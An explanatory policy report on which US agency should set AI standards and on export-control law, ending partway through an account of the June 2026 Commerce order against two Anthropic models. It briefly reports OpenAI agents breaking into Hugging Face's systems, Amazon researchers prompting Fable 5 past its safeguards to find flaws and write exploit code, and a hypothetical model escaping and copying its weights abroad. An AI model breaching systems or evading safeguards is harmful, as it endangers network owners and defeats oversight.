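# Which US agency should set and enforce AI standards, and the role of export-control institutions

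## The question and the agencies involved

The United States regulates aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors through agencies that Congress empowered to do so, but it has no such agency for artificial intelligence. Several federal bodies write guidance on AI, test AI systems or restrict the export of AI hardware. None has general authority to set and enforce binding rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Lawmakers and analysts have proposed giving that authority to one or another office in the Commerce Department, to the security or energy departments, or to a new regulator.

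According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, Congress had by June 2025 enacted no statute establishing broad authority over the development or use of AI. Little had changed eighteen months later, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described several bills and discussion drafts in circulation, some of them bipartisan, but no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final text. It is also hard to define in a statute which systems to regulate. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, treats "frontier model" as a moving benchmark, since the term covers whatever matches or exceeds the best systems of the day, so the agency chosen will have to keep updating its definition.

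Presidents have meanwhile relied on older laws. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey of those laws, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, found that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, but that several could support parts of one. These included the export regulations, consumer-protection law, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on that Act when it required developers to report training runs and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office. In June 2026 his Commerce Department used export controls to stop access to two models made by the American company Anthropic. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that by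 the end of July the Congressional Research Service was setting out options for Congress in light of the government's disputes with Anthropic, which had raised questions about whether the government had authority to restrict AI providers at all.

### Five different jobs

People who want an agency to "regulate AI" often mean different things. Writing standards means specifying what a developer should do, or how to measure what a model can do. Testing means running those measurements on a model, preferably before customers have it. Licensing is the power to decide whether a model may be released. Investigation begins after something has gone wrong and depends on access to logs, staff and computers. Punishment covers the fines, orders and lawsuits that follow a breach.

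The jobs involved in a single standard, such as one for cyber testing, can be split between agencies. Suppose a law required developers to test, before release, whether a model can break into a defended computer network without human help, and to keep any model that scores above a set limit from the general public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could write the test procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA) could set the limit, because judging which attacks are dangerous takes classified knowledge. The NSA already has a similar task under the executive order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary pre-release testing. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

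NIST's testing centre could then run the test, and a licensing office could decide whether the developer may release the model. If a licensed model later broke into a hospital's network, the government's civilian cyber agency could reconstruct how it happened. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a developer that misled customers about the model's test score.

No law requires a single agency to set AI standards, test systems against them and enforce them, but these tasks depend on one another. Without enforcement, a standard is only advisory. A licensing office without its own testers has to rely on the developer's claims or use another organization's laboratory.

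The federal government currently does some of these jobs and barely does others. It writes voluntary standards and runs voluntary tests, but it issues no general licence for releasing a model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the testing provisions of the June executive order, which expressly do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

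Investigation is perhaps the least developed of the five. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that a Senate subcommittee on disaster management opened an inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November a group of House members launched a caucus that is meant to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. For aircraft accidents, by contrast, the country has a permanent investigative board with its own engineers.

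### The candidates

NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory and does not act as a regulator. Its legal mission is to advance measurement science and support technical standards, most of which industry adopts voluntarily. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before release for national-security risks, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

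The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in the same department, but it issues licences and pursues violators under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Institute for Law & AI counted more than 3,000 items on the bureau's control list in 2024. The bureau's main link to AI has been through hardware, above all the licence requirement for sending advanced chips to China. It also surveys industries that matter for defence, but as of 2024 it had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

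The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the national laboratories, which run some of the government's largest supercomputers. Its scientists can judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device would work, a question that few people outside government may lawfully study in detail. Biden's order had required the department to build tools for assessing whether AI outputs could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber threats.

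The NSA, part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has no tradition of publicly supervising private companies, but its role in AI policy has grown because it shares responsibility for the classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of new models.

The Department of Homeland Security works on AI mostly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and pipelines defend theirs. CISA relies heavily on advice and cooperation. The Congressional Research Service lists CISA, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House's national cyber director among the bodies assigned in June 2026 to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

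The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law across most of the economy. Section 5 of its founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs no new AI law to act against an AI company that misleads its customers. It also enforces one AI-related statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes (AI Law Wiki, *United States Federal Authorities*). Neither law gives it the power to approve models before release.

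### The framework of April 2024

Most of the options now under discussion appear in a short framework that four senators put forward in 2024. On 16 April, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) sent it to the four colleagues who were leading the Senate's work on AI. The framework covers "extreme risks", meaning the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

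The text (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that are either broadly capable or built for one of the four dangerous fields. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers. Developers would notify an "oversight entity" before they began training, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. Before releasing the model, they would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model might be released for anyone to download and a riskier one only to vetted customers.

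The senators left the identity of the oversight entity open and offered four possibilities:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks;
- the Commerce Department, which "could leverage" NIST and BIS;
- the Energy Department, for its computing expertise and its experience with classified and restricted information;
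- a new agency, on the ground that frontier models pose risks that fit no existing agency's remit.

The senators' Commerce option named both NIST and the department's export-control bureau, which would have put technical expertise and licensing experience under one secretary. They did not say how the two would divide the work. The letter does not list the NSA or Homeland Security as a separate option, though it cites Homeland Security's warnings at length. Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it staffed with AI scientists and with specialists on loan from agencies that handle biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security.

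The framework also covers licensing and reporting in detail, but it contains no scale of fines and no procedure for investigating an accident. It can therefore support the case for a particular agency as a licensing and reporting body, but not as an enforcer or accident investigator.

By the end of the year its sponsors had settled on Commerce, but not on either of the two offices they had named. They and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan) states that the bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the department. The bill text is dated 19 December 2024 and records its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

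More recent proposals assign the work to different bodies. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for the safety board, on International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Work assigned | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Warner | Testing and verifying models | A process led by NIST |
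| Stop Rogue AI Act | Rep. Gottheimer | Standards for the secure use of AI agents | NIST |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Obernolte | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI safety board | Sens. Warner, Schatz and Kim | Permanent safety oversight | A board within Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Lieu | Shutdown orders in certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security |
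| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | Protecting the public from AI risks, with advanced development paused until the agency exists | A federal agency yet to be established |

Some of these proposals could become law together. For example, NIST could write standards for AI agents while Homeland Security held the power to shut down a system. Others would conflict, because two cabinet secretaries could end up with authority to halt the same model under different legal tests.

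### Congress after the November election

The choice now falls to Congress, where control is about to change because the Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the seat counts at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. When the new members take office on 3 January 2027, the majority will gain the power to subpoena agencies and companies.

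Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans to pass a law. President Trump can still veto it. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes his pre-election promise to become "Mr. Veto", followed by the remark that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Any agency that Congress picks in the next two years will almost certainly have to be acceptable to Trump.

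The Democrats have also not agreed on who in Congress should draft the law. Senator Ruben Gallego asked on 9 September for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that working groups cannot build lasting expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

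Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea of a select committee on AI in November and urged both candidates for majority leader to support it. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, told reporters that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". He also hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

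This dispute matters to the choice of agency because committees tend to protect the agencies they oversee. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees NIST and the FTC, the Banking Committee oversees export controls, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA. A bill drafted by one of these committees is more likely to build on the agency its members know. A select committee would weaken that tendency, though perhaps not by much, because Luján and Van Hollen both described a panel that would complement the existing committees, and Van Hollen said it would not take over their legislative work.

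Van Hollen lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has promised an ambitious AI agenda for January, prepared with the incoming committee chairs, but has not said whether he wants a new committee. The Associated Press reported that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not decided whether to create one or whether a federal law should override state AI laws.

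## How export controls work and how far they reach AI models

Unlike the government's AI testers, BIS can forbid a transaction and punish a company that goes ahead with it. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) it issues under the Act. This authority mostly covers goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country or pass to a foreigner. Whether BIS can regulate an AI model therefore depends on how the law classifies the model and who receives it.

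*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) explains that several export statutes overlap. The State Department licenses weapons and military technical data under a separate law. Most of the argument about AI models concerns BIS's rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

### From an item to a licence

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the Export Administration Regulations cover it. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title broadly defines an "item" as any commodity, software or technology, and "technology" as including intangible information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The regulations cover items in the United States, American items abroad and some foreign products made with American technology. They generally exclude material that is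 already publicly available.

The exporter then asks whether an export is taking place. Sending an item out of the country by any means, including electronically, is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. The law also covers reexports from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or use within a foreign country.

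Many exports need no licence. BIS requires one if its control list restricts the item for the destination country. Each entry on the list has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that isn't on the control list may still need a licence because of who will receive it. BIS keeps an Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese chip firm that BIS listed for allegedly trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation.

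The buyer's purpose can also trigger a licence requirement. Since the early 1990s, "catch-all" rules have prohibited exporting any item, even an ordinary one, without a licence if the exporter knows it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters count as knowing this if they are aware that it is highly probable, and they cannot plead ignorance if they deliberately avoided learning the facts.

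Other rules cover what Americans do, whatever item they use. ECRA lets the government control activities of "United States persons", including companies, that relate to specific weapons or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS's rules on such support cover any contract or service that a person knows may assist a prohibited use. According to CSET, they apply even when the software involved is foreign, open-source or otherwise not controlled. In December 2022, Congress expanded the provision, which had covered only military intelligence, to include foreign security and general intelligence services. BIS has to write regulations before it can use that power in full.

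Companies apply to BIS for a licence, but a 1995 executive order also lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, and an interagency Operating Committee takes up disagreements. For emerging or foundational technology, the U.S. Code allows that committee to decide by majority vote, so the other departments can outvote Commerce. The Commerce Secretary must also consider what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat from a proposed export of such technology (50 U.S.C. 4817, as reproduced by FindLaw).

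BIS can also require a licence from a single company without changing the list. It tells the company in an "is-informed" letter that a named transaction could involve a prohibited use or user and now needs a licence. The company must then stop the transaction until it has one, even if the item was previously uncontrolled. ECRA gives the Secretary a similar power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies by informing a person that a licence is required. This second power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which Congress required to include public notice and comment. Commerce cited both powers in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences for two models.

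BIS could instead publish an entry for a new kind of item at short notice. In 2012 it created a holding category, 0Y521, for previously uncontrolled items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. According to Akin's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, the government must work to persuade allied countries to adopt the same control within three years. With such an entry, every developer could see what is controlled, not only the recipient of a letter.

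### Public comment, court review and penalties

Most federal agencies make binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. They normally publish a draft, take comments and respond to them. A company that objects to the result can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. ECRA removes export controls from most of this system. Under section 4821 of the U.S. Code, the functions exercised under the export-control part of the Act are exempt from three groups of provisions:

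- section 553, which requires public notice and comment on new rules;
- sections 554 to 559, which govern formal hearings, sanctions and individual licensing decisions, along with the general definitions in section 551;
- sections 701 to 706, which provide for ordinary court review.

Congress kept some procedural requirements. BIS may impose a civil penalty only after notice and the opportunity for a formal hearing. The President must notify one committee in each chamber and explain the change before amending the EAR. But as worded, that duty covers amendments to the regulations, so it would not apply to a letter to one company.

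A company can also still bring some claims in court. It can argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials acted so far outside the statute that they had no power to act at all. The second claim is harder to win than an ordinary challenge because the court considers only whether the officials had the power to make the decision, not whether the decision was reasonable or well supported.

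The practical justification for the exemption is that export controls are often urgent and depend on classified information, and a long comment period would give a foreign buyer time to stockpile the item. BIS often invites comments anyway, though usually after a rule is in force. Three days after the June order, Joseph Hoefer warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that individual enforcement decisions on AI can accumulate until they function like a rule, although nobody has debated them as one.

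Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For civil violations, BIS's *Penalties* page gives a maximum, as of January 2025, of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke licences and deny a company its export privileges, which makes it unlawful for others to take part in its export transactions. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

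BIS can back these sanctions with its own investigations. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary may demand records, issue subpoenas, inspect and seize items, and authorise arrests and undercover operations. The Government Accountability Office, in a text reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), describes Commerce as solely responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the controls. But the Justice Department prosecutes the crimes, and the statute expressly preserves other agencies' enforcement powers.

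### The 2025 rule on model weights

Until 2025 the control list barely mentioned AI software. The Institute for Law & AI found an entry for "neural computers" and another for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which combined wider chip controls with the first general control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

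The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability and expected to raise the threshold over time, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The rule required a licence for every destination because a stolen or diverted copy can be sent anywhere instantly. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied jurisdictions could use an exception if they stored the weights under specified security conditions and kept them out of arms-embargoed countries. Otherwise, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for most of the world.

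BIS also claimed jurisdiction over closed models trained abroad on chips that fell under its rules. Since most advanced chips depend on some American technology, few closed models would have been outside its jurisdiction. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce the claim, or that foreign developers would even learn of it.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Restricting such a model would have had little point, because anyone could download a better one. Under this exemption, the control would have loosened whenever a stronger open model appeared, wherever it came from.

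BIS never enforced the weights control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but Commerce announced two days earlier that it planned to rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

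BIS formally rescinded the rule in an interim final rule released in mid-November 2026. The rescission was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, expected on 19 November according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The 2025 rule is a precedent for BIS's view that model weights can go on the control list, but it provides no evidence of how licensing them would work in practice, and no court ruled on it.

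### Is a model "technology"?

Model weights fit the statutory definition of an item fairly well, because they are intangible information needed to run a model. BIS classified them as technology on its control list in 2025. They could also be considered software, since a computer loads and runs them, and they would still be items. The classification matters mainly for foreign staff inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not other software.

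It is less clear that a working model, as distinct from its weights or code, is technology. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, called the June order the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as technology. Technology has to be information for developing, producing or using some other item, and the order did not name that item. The EAR's definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and referred to something else.

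The government can reply that the definition depends on what information does, and that a model contains a lot of information. A model that explains how to build a controlled radar component contains the necessary information in some form, even if nobody can locate it. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any capable model, and perhaps to a well-read engineer, and it would leave BIS with no obvious limit on what it could control.

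Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues more narrowly that export controls apply to what a model produces, so a controlled schematic remains controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading American developers, with help from an expert on the State Department's weapons-export rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, so the test showed that the problem exists but not how large it is.

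If outputs are exports, the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who may use the model and under what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so BIS need not prove intent, and a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model. Compliance would be very difficult because classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and whether it can be shared depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. A developer cannot do that for every response, and blocking whole fields of engineering would ruin the product for legitimate users. The outputs argument gives BIS a sounder legal footing than treating the whole model as technology, but developers could not fully comply with the resulting rule.

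### Is online use an export?

Most customers use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's computers, and never receive the model's weights. For years BIS advised that this sort of remote use is generally not an export. Its advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website in 2026. BIS reasoned that a provider who lets a customer use software remotely, without handing over technology or source code, has not sent the customer a controlled item. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

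Commerce took the opposite position in June 2026, when it treated access to Anthropic's models as a controlled release. The statute gives that position some support, because Congress defined "export" as a term that "includes" shipment, transmission and release, and did not say that the list was complete. A foreign intelligence service that wants a working cyberattack can get it from the model's answers without the weights. The advisory opinions are also administrative guidance rather than law enacted by Congress, and they were written with spreadsheets and rented servers in mind.

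The older view still seems stronger for ordinary customers. The statute's wording concerns the movement of an item, and an online customer receives no copy of the model. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would authorise it to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, also counts against the broader reading. WilmerHale took that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt, but it is harder to explain why an agency would ask for a power it already had.

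Under ordinary administrative law, an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give reasons, and a court can reject poor ones. ECRA exempts BIS's export controls from the court-review provisions that impose this duty. A company that relied on the 2014 opinion therefore has to show that BIS lacks the power altogether, because showing that BIS never explained its reversal is not enough.

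The rule BIS released in November 2026 also covers remote access, but to chips. It requires a licence when a party knows that advanced chips are destined for a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The requirement can also apply later, if a foreign data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive.

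WilmerHale sees this as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority from exporting chips to renting them out. BIS can at least base that authority on chips it regulated when they left the United States. A model that runs in the United States may involve no exported hardware, and its weights never leave the country. The November rule therefore gives only limited support to a claim that BIS can regulate online use of American models.

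The Remote Access Security Act, one of two bills that would fill the gaps, would largely settle whether BIS may control online use, but only for items already subject to the EAR. It would leave open whether a model, as opposed to its weights, is such an item. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026 and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress enacts it.

The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of May 2024, would have given the government express power to require licenses for exports of AI systems that pose serious national-security risks, and to control Americans' activities involving those systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If both bills had become law, BIS would have had a much firmer basis for controlling foreign use of frontier models.

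### Published models and free speech

Published software and information, meaning material made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", generally fall outside the EAR. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that BIS generally cannot use the regulations to stop someone from publishing free and open-source software. A developer may therefore need a licence to send unpublished weights to a single customer in Brazil but not to post them publicly.

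That outcome makes sense for textbooks and academic papers, which the government has little hope of recalling, but less sense for a dangerous model on the day before its release. BIS could try to narrow the exclusion, which is part of its own regulations, but Congress has set some limits. The Secretary may not use the emerging-technology power against material protected by section 1702(b), which shields many publications and other informational materials from trade restrictions.

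The exclusion also protects online services less than one might expect. Just Security points out that a public chatbot's answer does not count as published just because anyone can open an account, since the answer goes to one person. The rules on Americans' activities may apply even to published models. An American who uses a freely downloadable model to help a foreign government build a biological weapon is breaking the law, even though the download was lawful.

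The exclusion stems from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A licence that someone must obtain before publishing is a "prior restraint", which courts treat with great suspicion. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should carry First Amendment protections either way.

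The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code could be protected expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code deserves protection, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. These cases do not settle whether the government can control intangible code, though Hoefer treats the encryption disputes as having established that it can.

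Export controls on model weights may be easier to defend in court than controls on source code. Programmers learn from reading one another's code, but people don't read billions of weights to find out what a developer thinks, so a court could treat releasing weights as delivering a tool rather than as speech. However, researchers study weights and build on them, and developers make expressive choices when they decide how a model should respond. The government could more easily defend a control on sending secret weights to one foreign company than a ban on publishing them.

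Procedure could matter as much as the definition of speech. In *Bernstein* the panel objected partly to the lack of firm deadlines and of meaningful court review, and ECRA's exemption from ordinary review is open to the same objection. CSET suggests that controls on the activities of Americans avoid the prior-restraint problem because they regulate conduct rather than information. That distinction works for a company helping a foreign weapons programme, but it would be much harder to sustain if the "activity" were publication.

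### One model, four cases

Suppose an American company has a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The weights are secret, no entry on the control list covers them, and BIS has not sent the company a letter.

| Case | Does export law apply? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The company sends the weights to a server in Ireland | Plainly | An item leaves the country |
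| A foreign engineer works on the model in California | Plainly for source code, very probably for weights | Technology or source code passes to a foreign person |
| A customer in Brazil uses the model online | Disputed | No copy of the model leaves the company |
| American staff run a dangerous test inside the company | No | No export and no foreign person |

Copying a model's weights to a server in Ireland is an export, even if the company owns the server and whether the weights count as software or as technology. Without an entry on the control list, the company needs a licence only if the recipient or the intended use is restricted. BIS has ample legal power to change that but has not used it. It could add an entry to the list or, if it saw a risk of a prohibited use, send the company a letter requiring a licence.

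If a Canadian citizen works in a US laboratory on a work visa, giving her source code is a deemed export to Canada. Giving her model weights is also a deemed export if the weights count as technology, which is how BIS classified them in 2025. In either case, a licence is needed only if BIS controls the item for Canada. The restriction no longer applies if she becomes a US permanent resident.

The law is less certain if a foreign employee can only type questions into the model. An answer containing controlled technology could still be a deemed export. Just Security notes that models used internally may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. Universities and defence contractors already handle such risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits and logs. An AI company could adopt these plans without dismissing its foreign staff.

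**A foreign customer online.** Under the advisory opinions, the customer in Brazil receives a service and the model is not exported. Under the reasoning behind the June 2026 order, giving her access is a release that can require a licence. Even under the advisory opinions, an answer might contain controlled technology, such as details needed to produce a listed weapon component.

The customer's identity can be enough to require a licence. If she works for a Chinese military intelligence agency, the company may not knowingly provide the service without one, whether or not anything has been "exported", because the rules on Americans' support for such agencies apply. BIS took a related approach in May 2025, when it warned that supplying computing services to train models for companies based in China can be a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds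 Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. These controls give BIS a solid basis for blocking particular customers, but a much weaker one for requiring a licence for every foreigner.

**A dangerous test with only US persons.** The company turns off some of the model's safeguards and lets it attack a copy of a hospital network. All the staff are American, and the computers are in Texas. According to CSET, export controls do not or could not reach activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. BIS therefore cannot use export law to demand a safety plan or stop the test, even if the test is reckless and the model might escape onto the internet.

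A narrow exception covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The government can control Americans' work on them anywhere, so a project to design a pathogen with the model could violate the rules even inside Texas. The list of subjects in the U.S. Code does not include cyberattacks by private parties or loss of control over an AI system. If the model broke out and copied its weights to a computer abroad, that might well be an export, but the test would already have gone wrong. BIS would need authority from outside export law to supervise a test like this one before it starts. Its 2024 proposal to make developers report on training and testing relied on the Defense Production Act.

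## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Letters and company statements establish the order's terms and the dates access ended and resumed. Accounts of why officials acted and who persuaded whom come mostly from unnamed people, several of whom have a stake in the dispute.

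### A way around the safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was available to the public and had automated filters, called classifiers, that were meant to catch dangerous requests and block the answers. Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and released it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

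According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards.

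Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In February the Defense Secretary had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after it sought to bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The two sides also disagreed over access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, some officials already wanted export controls before the discovery that gave them an opportunity to impose them.

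Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that they could prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on 11 June, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say this happened almost by accident, because the call was about something else. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

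### The letter of 12 June

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official, to Axios |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 pm | Commerce's letter arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |

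The 90-minute period that many reports mention therefore came from the telephone call, and would have ended almost three hours before the letter arrived. The letter included no grace period.

The order was an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

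Lutnick cited the power over emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the letter, wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he had cited that risk. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

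The order was also much wider than the second power. The regulation concerns a list of countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied equally to customers in Canada and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the intelligence concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for responding with a worldwide licence requirement. That objection holds even if online access to a model counts as an export, which lawyers dispute.

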